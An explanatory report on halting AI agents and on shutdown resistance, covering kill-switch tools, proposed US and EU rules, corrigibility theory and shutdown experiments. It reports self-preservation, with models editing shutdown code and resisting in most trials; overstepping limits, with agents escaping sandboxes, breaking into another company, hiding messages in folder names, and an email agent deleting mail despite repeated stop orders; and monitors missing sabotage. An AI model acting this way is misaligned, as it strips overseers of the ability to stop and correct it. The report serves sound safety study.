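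An engineer stopping AI agents that can start sub-agents should first block new agents from starting and cut off their credentials, then end the running processes. Suppose she only ended processes, at 12 agents a minute, while each running agent started one sub-agent a minute. With 12 agents running, the number would stay the same, and with more than 12 it would grow.

Revoking a credential may not cut off access immediately. Some services accept an access token until the expiry time written in it, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. An agent with a one-hour token could keep using such a service for up to an hour after the operator closed its account.

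Commercial tools now combine some of these steps. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

No such tool can undo an action that has already taken effect. If the agent has unlocked the front door before it is stopped, the door stays unlocked until someone locks it.

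### Work that can resume after a stop

A stopped agent may leave its plan, notes and unfinished files in storage. If the householder's agent has saved "enter 4417 at eleven" in a task file, a new session the next evening could load the file and continue the task. Ending a task for good also means deleting the plan and any notes that software could use to rebuild it.

Agents can quickly replace what an operator removes, as OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows. During cybersecurity tests, the company's agents escaped their isolated computers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a message board that the agents improvised in a shared store of software packages and used to build on one another's work.

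OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the store went down. Its staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which also wiped the message board. The staff leading the response didn't know about the board, and the company resumed the tests. By 8 July, agents had created a new board by writing messages in folder names. The wipe had deleted the messages but left the models with the same tasks and the same ability to find another channel. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July and later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

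Stopping the runs also couldn't retrieve anything the agents had taken or copied elsewhere. In September, Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked OpenAI where the credentials and data had gone and what had happened to them. He also complained that the company hadn't released its logs of the incident.

Deleting an agent's data immediately after stopping it can destroy evidence that investigators need. An operator can instead move the files to storage that no agent can read, and keep the model's weights without allowing anyone to run the model.

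### The agent that went on clearing an inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on making AI systems act as people intend as director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her personal email. She ran it on a small Mac computer and controlled it from her phone.

Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She had told the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. It began deleting mail anyway. At 6:00 p.m., she asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes, she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands. She had to run to the computer and end its processes there. The agent later said it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, in an exchange quoted by The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes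 emails without permission*.

Yue blamed compaction, the summarising of older conversation to save space. The same workflow had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. This is plausible, since compaction is known to lose instructions. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* gives the same explanation, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* more cautiously attributes the explanation to Yue.

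Some details leave room for doubt about Yue's explanation. When she asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That is weak evidence that the instruction had survived, because her question repeated it and the model could have simply agreed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. She said she hadn't worked this part out yet. Confirming her explanation would require the summary the agent was using when it began deleting emails.

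Even if she was right, the lost instruction explains why the deletions began but not why they continued after she had sent three new orders to stop. The software may have held her messages until a series of commands had finished, or the model may have received them and continued. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". If so, sending that word alone might have let ordinary software halt the agent, without relying on the model to interpret it.

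The agent wrote that it would save her rule permanently, and it edited its memory file, whose contents survive compaction. But a saved rule is still text that the model may fail to follow. It would be safer to let the agent read mail but not delete it, and have a separate program grant permission to delete only after she had approved a list.

### OpenAI's plans for automatic shutdown

Yue needed a few minutes to reach her computer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its staff up to an hour to pause a training run or test. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have to pause the training or test unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent that issued a command every ten seconds could issue 360 in that hour.

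OpenAI wants to remove this delay for the most severe cases. On 2 September, it told Casar and Doris Matsui, another House Democrat, that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). OpenAI's August report had already described fully autonomous shutdown as the eventual goal.

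Later that month, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported in its headline that the company's kill switch had failed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI paused the training of its most powerful models and restarted it on 1 October without internet access. The models now train on stored copies of web pages, so there are fewer outside systems to check after a stop.

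OpenAI has since introduced a central stop system called Control Room, described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Each research job has an identifier, and the software running the model must request permission from Control Room before it generates a reply. Once a person or a monitoring model stops the job, Control Room denies these requests, and generation ends within 35 seconds of the decision.

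The delay exists because the software stores recent permissions briefly instead of checking them on every request. At 50 tokens a second, a model could write another 1,750 tokens in 35 seconds, enough for many short commands. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

If Control Room fails, all model requests stop until it works again. This follows the same principle as an emergency stop button whose circuit opens, stopping the machine, when a wire breaks. The rule applied first to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to its other research. It suits research jobs, which can usually wait, but a robot carrying a pan of hot soup would need an onboard program to put the pan down if the remote model stopped responding.

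An automatic stop also depends on detecting the problem. Axios reports on Anthropic's test of a system that monitors its models for sabotage. The company ran 40 simulated attacks through the system ten times each. The system missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight in all ten trials. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

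### The American bill

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order these measures after a serious incident.

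The bill covers a system if its training used more than $100 million worth of computing, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A home robot's maker would probably fall below these limits, but the company supplying the robot's language model might not.

An incident could be an unintended action by the system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. It could also be the system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitor, or entering a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. The company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

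After a shutdown order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The government would then check by audit or inspection. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order.

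The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. It excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a security test. The main model was also internal and unavailable to outside customers. A lawyer could argue that the bill would still apply, because the test stopped being controlled when the agents reached another company's servers and because GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was a commercial model.

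In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise, he and Moran will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January 2027, when Lieu will hold the fourth-highest Democratic post in the House.

Democrats will control Congress from January, but President Trump has opposed measures that might hold back the AI industry, according to the Associated Press (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for some AI rules, including mandatory kill switches, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

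### Stop buttons in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act includes a stop requirement that doesn't apply yet. Under Article 14, providers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. For a humanoid, a safe state might mean kneeling on the floor, so a button that only cut the power might not be enough.

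Article 14, like the Act's logging duties for high-risk systems, will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A household robot outside both groups won't need a stop button under this article, though other product safety rules may require one.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had a separate power, under Article 93, to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model in the EU, as explained in The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The power concerns a model's availability on the market. It doesn't give the Commission a technical switch, so the company would have to carry out the order. The Next Web found no public record of whether the Commission had used the power.

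### Wrongful stops and misuse of the power

Stopping a system by mistake can cause harm. If a care robot is lifting a man out of the bath, a Category 0 stop may drop him. Remotely shutting down an AI model can affect many more people, because thousands of products may rely on it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the concern that an ordered shutdown could interrupt businesses that depend on the model.

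Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if real danger is rare. Suppose ten in a million agent sessions are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 safe sessions produces nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If every alarm caused a full shutdown, about 99% of the shutdowns would be mistakes.

Waiting for certainty also carries risk. One OpenAI team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Pausing the tests then would have delayed research, but it might have prevented the break-in. A company can act early with less disruption by taking a smaller measure first, such as suspending one session or removing its internet access. The American bill would require the government to consider such graduated measures when it writes the rules, including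 a switch to a backup system or an earlier model, as well as the risk to critical infrastructure.

Critics can object that the bill would let the Secretary decide that an incident had occurred and order a shutdown without asking a court first. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is broad. It could arguably cover a coding agent that misunderstood a request and deleted the wrong files, because the agent had pursued a goal its operator didn't intend. A government that wanted to punish a company might use such a mistake as a pretext, and the company could lose customers before a court ruled. Supporters can point out that the order has to be proportionate, that Congress must receive a report and that the company can appeal. Requiring a judge's approval within a day or two would add protection without delaying the first response.

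Criminals may also want to control the switch. Someone who broke into a robot maker's stop system could disable every security robot it had sold, and an attack that disrupted Control Room could halt OpenAI's research. Makers can require two people to approve a remote shutdown of a whole fleet, while still letting anyone in danger press the button on an individual robot. A burglar could press that button too, but a householder shouldn't need a password to stop a robot that is crushing someone's hand.

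Other critics doubt that a legal shutdown power would reach the systems that matter most. A company can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and someone may run them in another country. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid licence. Withholding the licence would stop the chip, but someone might find a way around the lock. Axios reports that existing versions of the lock would need stronger protection against this, and that the countries with access to these chips would have to coordinate to put the lock on all the most advanced ones. Even then, chips already in use without a lock would keep running.

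## Why a machine might resist being stopped or changed

A stop control protects people only while the system it controls does not interfere with it. Apart from a separate stop circuit, most ways of stopping or correcting an AI system depend on programs, networks and people, all of which a capable agent could influence.

People need such controls because they often discover that they have given a system the wrong goal only once it is in use. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which a program evolved designs for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead of generating a signal, one design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) mentions a program that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing.

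A home robot rewarded for keeping a hallway clear might throw out shoes and medicine. Its owner would then have to stop it, and its maker would have to change its goal by rewriting its instructions, retraining the model or restoring earlier weights.

### Staying on as a means to other goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would tend towards certain harmful behaviours unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he gives the example of a chess-playing robot, which can't play chess once someone switches it off. If the robot chooses actions by how much chess they lead to, actions that keep it running score higher than actions that let someone switch it off, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself.

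Suppose a home robot scores one point per chore and has time for 20 more chores tonight. There is a 10% chance that the householder will switch it off before it starts. If it leaves the switch alone, it will score an average of 0.9 × 20 = 18 points. Blocking the switch takes as long as one chore but guarantees 19 points, so a robot that only maximises its score will block it.

The same reasoning applies to changing a machine's goal. In Omohundro's example, someone wants to give a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The change would be disastrous by the agent's current goal, so the agent has reason to prevent it. Soares and colleagues add that this remains true even if the system works out that its programmers intended a different goal, because it still chooses actions using the goal it has. It might then behave as the programmers intended only until they could no longer correct it.

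Omohundro allows three exceptions. A system's goal might refer to the stored goal itself, a system might delete unused parts of a goal to save storage, or it might deter an attacker by adding a commitment to retaliate. He considers the first two unlikely in practice.

The argument assumes that the system chooses actions by their predicted consequences, can foresee a shutdown and has some means of preventing it. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, can plan its moves but has no information about its own shutdown and no way to prevent it. Omohundro also expects capable systems to become maximisers with consistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles, using up fuel without ever being better off. A system that could rewrite itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies.

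The main objection is that a system can have other goals that outweigh staying on. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that respect for human preferences, for instance, could conflict with self-preservation. If the home robot lost five points for overriding a person, it would score 14 points by blocking the switch and still score 18 by leaving it alone. Thorstad also argues that a global catastrophe would defeat many goals, so a system with such goals would have reason to accept a shutdown that prevented the catastrophe.

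Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties are enough. A system that gains from staying on has an incentive to look for a method the penalty doesn't cover. A robot penalized for touching its switch, for example, might instead keep the householder talking in the kitchen. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating element. The disagreement is about whether developers can give a system real regard for people's decisions, or only a list of forbidden methods.

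A mathematical version of Omohundro's argument tries to avoid assuming any particular goal. As Thorstad explains it, Krakovna and Kramar assumed in 2023 that a trained system is equally likely to have any goal that fits its training. They then considered a new situation in which the system can shut down or do something else indefinitely. For any goal that favours shutdown, swapping the values of the two outcomes gives an equally likely goal that favours continuing, provided the system gives enough weight to the future. If there are nine such alternatives, at most about one goal in ten would favour shutdown.

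Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because trained models carry what they learn into new situations. Similarly, a person who has learned not to steal a garden snake won't steal an albino snake just because she has never seen one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier theorem of this kind, that we can't infer much about what an agent will do from what most rearrangements of its values would favour. These objections weaken the claim that training is likely to produce resistance, but they don't show that resistance is unlikely.

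### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that gains by leaving its off switch alone. The robot's goal is to benefit a human, but it is uncertain what would benefit her. It can act before she can intervene, switch itself off, or defer to her by proposing the action and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

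Suppose the robot finds a box of old papers in the hall and could throw it out. Throwing it out is worth +10 to the householder if the papers are junk and −20 if they include her passport. The robot assigns these two cases probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switching off: 0

Deferring to a human who makes no errors: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the robot learns from the householder's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human makes no errors, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the outcome could be either good or bad.

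The result depends on the human's decision being linked to her interests. If the switch shut the robot down at random half the time, deferring would be worth 0.5 × (−2) = −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the householder makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the papers are junk or not. Deferring is then worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e

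This is positive when e is below 3/7, or about 43%. A more confident robot, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, has much less to gain from asking.

| | Probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 | Probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switching off | 0 | 0 |
| Deferring, no human errors | 6 | 9.9 |
| Deferring, human errs with probability e | 6 − 14e | 9.9 − 10.1e |
| Deferring is best while e is below | About 43% | About 2% |

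If the householder errs one time in 20, the first robot waits for her decision and the second acts without her. When the second robot's confidence is justified, acting is better, gaining her 9.7 points on average instead of about 9.4. But if the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, she loses 2 points on average when the robot acts, while she would have gained 5.3 if it had waited. A robot that is wrongly confident is therefore the least likely to let her correct it.

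A robot can also be right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. Designers also can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be unable to tell which actions were worth proposing. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

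### When the robot's model of people is wrong

The calculation uses the robot's own estimates, and later critics focus on how these could be wrong. In 2018, Ryan Carey argued that programming errors in a robot's model of human values can remove its incentive to follow a shutdown command. Sven Neth's *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025) adds that a robot might not defer if it doesn't value learning, or if it isn't certain that deferring would teach it what people actually prefer.

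Soares and colleagues had raised a similar problem in 2015. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The system might experiment to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It would be uncertain about which drug works best, but not about whether inner satisfaction was the right goal.

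Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game is also limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about the papers elsewhere, it might disable the switch, read them and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is prone to error, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't always enough, as the first robot shows when e exceeds 43%.

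One reply is that a request to stop should itself change the robot's estimates. Thorstad makes this argument about catastrophes, and it can be tested on the confident robot. Before the householder speaks, it puts the chance of a bad outcome at 1%. She then tells it to stop, and she is wrong 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a bad outcome rises to:

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 16%

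If the bad outcome is worth −20, acting still has an expected value of about 5, so the robot should ignore her request. If it is worth −500, the expected value of acting falls from 4.9 before the request to about −72 after it, so the robot should stop. The reply therefore works best where the possible harm is greatest. But it fails if the robot's model assigns the harm zero probability, because no request can raise that probability. The programming errors Carey describes could cause this.

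### Learning to avoid interruptions

A robot that learns by trial and error can develop resistance to shutdown without calculating anything about its off switch in advance. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Its average reward for outdoor work falls to 0.5, and it learns to stay indoors, though nobody intended the shutdowns to teach it that. A more capable robot might learn to disable the off switch instead.

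Orseau and Armstrong call a robot safely interruptible if, even after repeated stops, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They begin by treating a stop as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour rather than as part of its surroundings. Whether the robot then learns to avoid stops depends on how it updates its estimates.

Two standard methods keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. Q-learning updates it like this:

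Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The update rule of the other method, Sarsa, looks almost the same:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the next situation. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. In Q-learning, the maximum covers every action available in s′, whether or not the robot takes it, while in Sarsa, a′ is the action the robot takes next.

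Suppose a home robot gets no reward for walking to the stairs. Once there, it gets a reward of 1 for carrying the laundry up or 0 for standing still. It estimates the value of walking to the stairs at 1, and its learning rate α is 0.1 and its discount factor γ is 1. This time the householder stops it at the stairs, so it stands still.

Q-learning: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0 + 1) = 1

Sarsa: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0 + 0) = 0.9

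Q-learning updates its estimates using the best available action, which here is carrying the laundry up, so the stop makes no difference to them. Sarsa instead uses the action the stop forced on the robot. If the householder stops the robot half the time, Sarsa's estimate for taking the stairs settles around 0.5. If folding laundry downstairs gives a reward of 0.6, a robot using Sarsa learns to avoid the stairs.

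Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a version called Safe Sarsa. After a stop, it updates the estimate using an action drawn from the robot's normal behaviour instead of the action the stop forced.

The proofs require the robot to keep exploring, so a press of the button can't always take effect at first. The chance that it does must start below 100% and rise towards it over time. This would be awkward in a house, because an emergency stop has to work on the first press. But a button that always worked could leave the robot with too little experience of the places where people always stop it.

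It is also unclear whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong single out policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly instead of comparing estimates for each action. Developers commonly use methods of this kind to train language models by reinforcement learning. Planned stops raise another difficulty, because the robot can't behave as if they would never come. If the householder switches it off every night at two, it should put down whatever it is carrying beforehand.

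### Paying for a shutdown

An operator needs more than a system that ignores past interruptions. Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. A corrigible system should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure that any new agents it creates are corrigible too. A robot that obeyed the stop button but left its sub-agents running would fail the last requirement.

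Designers could reward a system for shutting down, to make up for what it loses by doing so. Soares and colleagues prove that the system then has an incentive to prevent the shutdown if the reward is too small, and to cause one if the reward is too large.

Suppose a robot scores 10 points if it stays on for an evening's work, or c points if the householder presses a button to shut it down. If the robot doesn't try to influence her, there is a 50% chance she presses it. The robot can lower that chance to 10% by trying to dissuade her, or raise it to 90% by annoying her. If it does either and stays on, it scores 9 points instead of 10.

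| Payment for shutdown | Leave her alone: 5 + 0.5c | Talk her out of it: 8.1 + 0.1c | Provoke her: 0.9 + 0.9c |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| c = 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| c = 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With these numbers, the robot leaves her alone only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. If manipulating her had no downside for the robot, only a c of exactly 10 would remove the incentive. Soares and colleagues warn that a system that gets a large reward when its button is pressed, but can't reach the button itself, might do harm on purpose to get people to press it.

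Armstrong had explored the idea behind a payment of exactly 10 in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI could try to control the detonator or the person, but it would have no reason to do so if it were indifferent to the explosion.

It is difficult to keep a robot indifferent to being switched off, because the reward for shutting down has to change with the value of whatever the robot is doing. An indifferent robot also has no reason to protect the button. If a mop knocked the button's wire loose, reporting it would take time away from the chores and gain the robot nothing. Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all their requirements.

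*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) instead proposes using the incentive by building systems whose goal is to be shut down. If such a system escaped human control and reached its off button, it would press the button, which would limit the harm and warn people about its abilities. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the risk of the system manipulating people into shutting it down is less serious than it appears. The idea is most convincing where the system can reach its own button, since it then has no need to provoke anyone.

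### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks which properties of an agent create the conflict. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses its button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In his theorems, an agent prefers one outcome to another if it behaves as though it does, so "prefers" doesn't imply feelings.

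The first theorem states that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers it to be pressed will try to make that happen. Most of the conditions are basic rules of consistent choice. For example, an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it ranks a short run with three facts equally with a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that long run. Each long run can therefore be ranked equally with at most one short run. There are 6 × 6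 = 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, and at most six can be ranked equally. In the other 30 or more, the agent prefers one length of run to the other, which gives it a reason to influence the button.

A useful agent must sometimes be patient, accepting a worse result now for a better one later. In the third theorem, Thornley shows that a patient agent will, in some cases, also give up something now to prevent or cause a later press of the shutdown button. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up.

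Thorstad challenges the first theorem's condition that the agent cares only about the outcome, not about whether it tampered with the button. He compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat something it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent that values following requests could similarly prefer to stay on but shut down when asked.

Thornley considered training agents to avoid tampering with their shutdown buttons. He doubts anyone could confirm that this aversion was strong and general enough to hold in every likely situation, because people understand the inner workings of AI systems so poorly. Thorstad replies that an agent needs this training only if it would otherwise disregard people's wishes even when the stakes were catastrophic, and the theorems don't show that it would. The theorems can't predict how any particular robot will behave, but they remain useful to designers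 because an agent that reliably leaves its button alone must violate at least one of their conditions.

### An agent that doesn't rank everything

Thornley's own proposal is to drop completeness, the condition that an agent must rank every pair of options or treat them as exactly equal. People often don't meet this condition. Someone unable to choose between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains may still be undecided after the seaside hotel adds a free breakfast. If they had valued the two trips exactly equally, the free breakfast would have led them to choose the seaside.

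Thornley's agents have preferences only between runs of the same length. They prefer five facts to four in a short run, but have no preference between any short run and any long one. Suppose such a robot would complete one fewer chore if it blocked its off switch, however long it ran. Leaving the switch alone would be better at every length, so the robot would not block it.

Thorstad describes tests of this idea by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who included Thornley. They trained agents in small grid games to collect coins, with a button that made the game last longer. The reward encouraged the agents to vary the length of their games. The researchers then measured how evenly each agent spread its choices over the available lengths:

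neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

With two possible game lengths, an agent that always chooses the same one scores 0. A split of 90% to 10% scores about 0.47, and an even split scores 1. The researchers also measured usefulness. For each game length, they calculated the share of the available coins that the agent collects, then averaged this over the lengths it chooses. The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

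Thorstad objects that an agent can get a perfect usefulness score and still collect far fewer coins than it could have. If a short game offers one coin and a long game two, a neutral agent, which chooses evenly between them, collects 1.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent always extends the game and collects two. If the long game offers 100 coins, the averages are 50.5 and 100. The neutral agent still gets a perfect score because it collects every coin available at each length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

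Thorstad compares the reasoning of Thornley's agent to that of someone who refuses to pay taxes because he will be better off keeping the money whether or not he goes to jail. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. The agent similarly ignores how its choices affect how long it runs. That makes it less likely to resist being switched off, but a home robot that reasoned this way could be as willing to let its battery run flat as to recharge it and finish the laundry.

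*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines gaps in an agent's preferences with the uncertainty of the off-switch game. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. If a robot ranked obeying the stop button above all its chores in this way, no amount of laundry would give it a reason to block the switch.

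## What shutdown experiments on AI models have found

Since 2025, researchers have run experiments to measure how often language models resist shutdown, because nobody can work this out from goals and incentives alone. They give a model a task, announce or start a shutdown, and record what the model does. Some models interfered with the shutdown in most trials under one set of instructions and in none under another.

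### A robot dog with a shutdown button

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a technical report from early 2026, describes a test in which a language model controlled a four-legged robot. The model received pictures from the robot's camera and sent back movement commands. The researchers told it to patrol a room with a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". Pressing the button would switch the robot off at its next action. When the model saw a person press it, the model sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the code that would carry it out.

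This happened in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and in 52 of 100 simulated ones. Ten trials are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The difference between the two results could be chance, because a robot that resists 52% of the time would resist in three or fewer of ten trials about 14% of the time. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it in the simulation.

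The model was able to interfere with the shutdown because it had access to the robot's code and time to respond. After the button press, the robot kept running until its next action. A separate stop circuit would have prevented this interference.

### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

Before the robot test, Palisade had studied the same behaviour in software on a much larger scale. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model requested simple maths problems one at a time. Partway through, it received a warning that its next request would shut the machine down. The model could request the next problem and leave the work unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and keep working.

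The models differed greatly in how often they resisted shutdown. According to Thorstad's account of the study, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. When the user's message told them to allow it, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in only 2% of trials, but the instruction had less effect on Grok 4. The table combines figures from Thorstad and News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*.

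| What Grok 4 was given | Trials in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| Only the warning | 92.6% |
| A user's message telling it to allow the shutdown | 72% |
| A user's message adding that this applies even if the shutdown interferes with the task | 67% |
| A user's message putting shutdown above any other instruction | 2% |
| An instruction in the system prompt to allow the shutdown | 97% |

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which come before the conversation. Models are supposed to give these more weight than a user's message, but Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey a shutdown instruction in the system prompt than one in the user's message. A robot maker would naturally put a rule such as "always allow a shutdown" in the system prompt, so a test that puts it only in the user's message could make the robot look safer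 than it is.

### Were the instructions ambiguous?

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were resolving a conflict between two instructions, one to finish the problems and one to accept the shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they recreated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Gemini complied immediately |
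|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same priority, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, including attempts to save work or hand in answers early, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful interference. The clearer instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs for each version.

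Gemini's written reasoning supports the researchers' explanation. In the version with an advance instruction, whenever the model didn't comply, its reasoning mentioned a need to finish the task or save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also suggested that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player told that picking up a key will end the game might assume that the real challenge is to get the key anyway.

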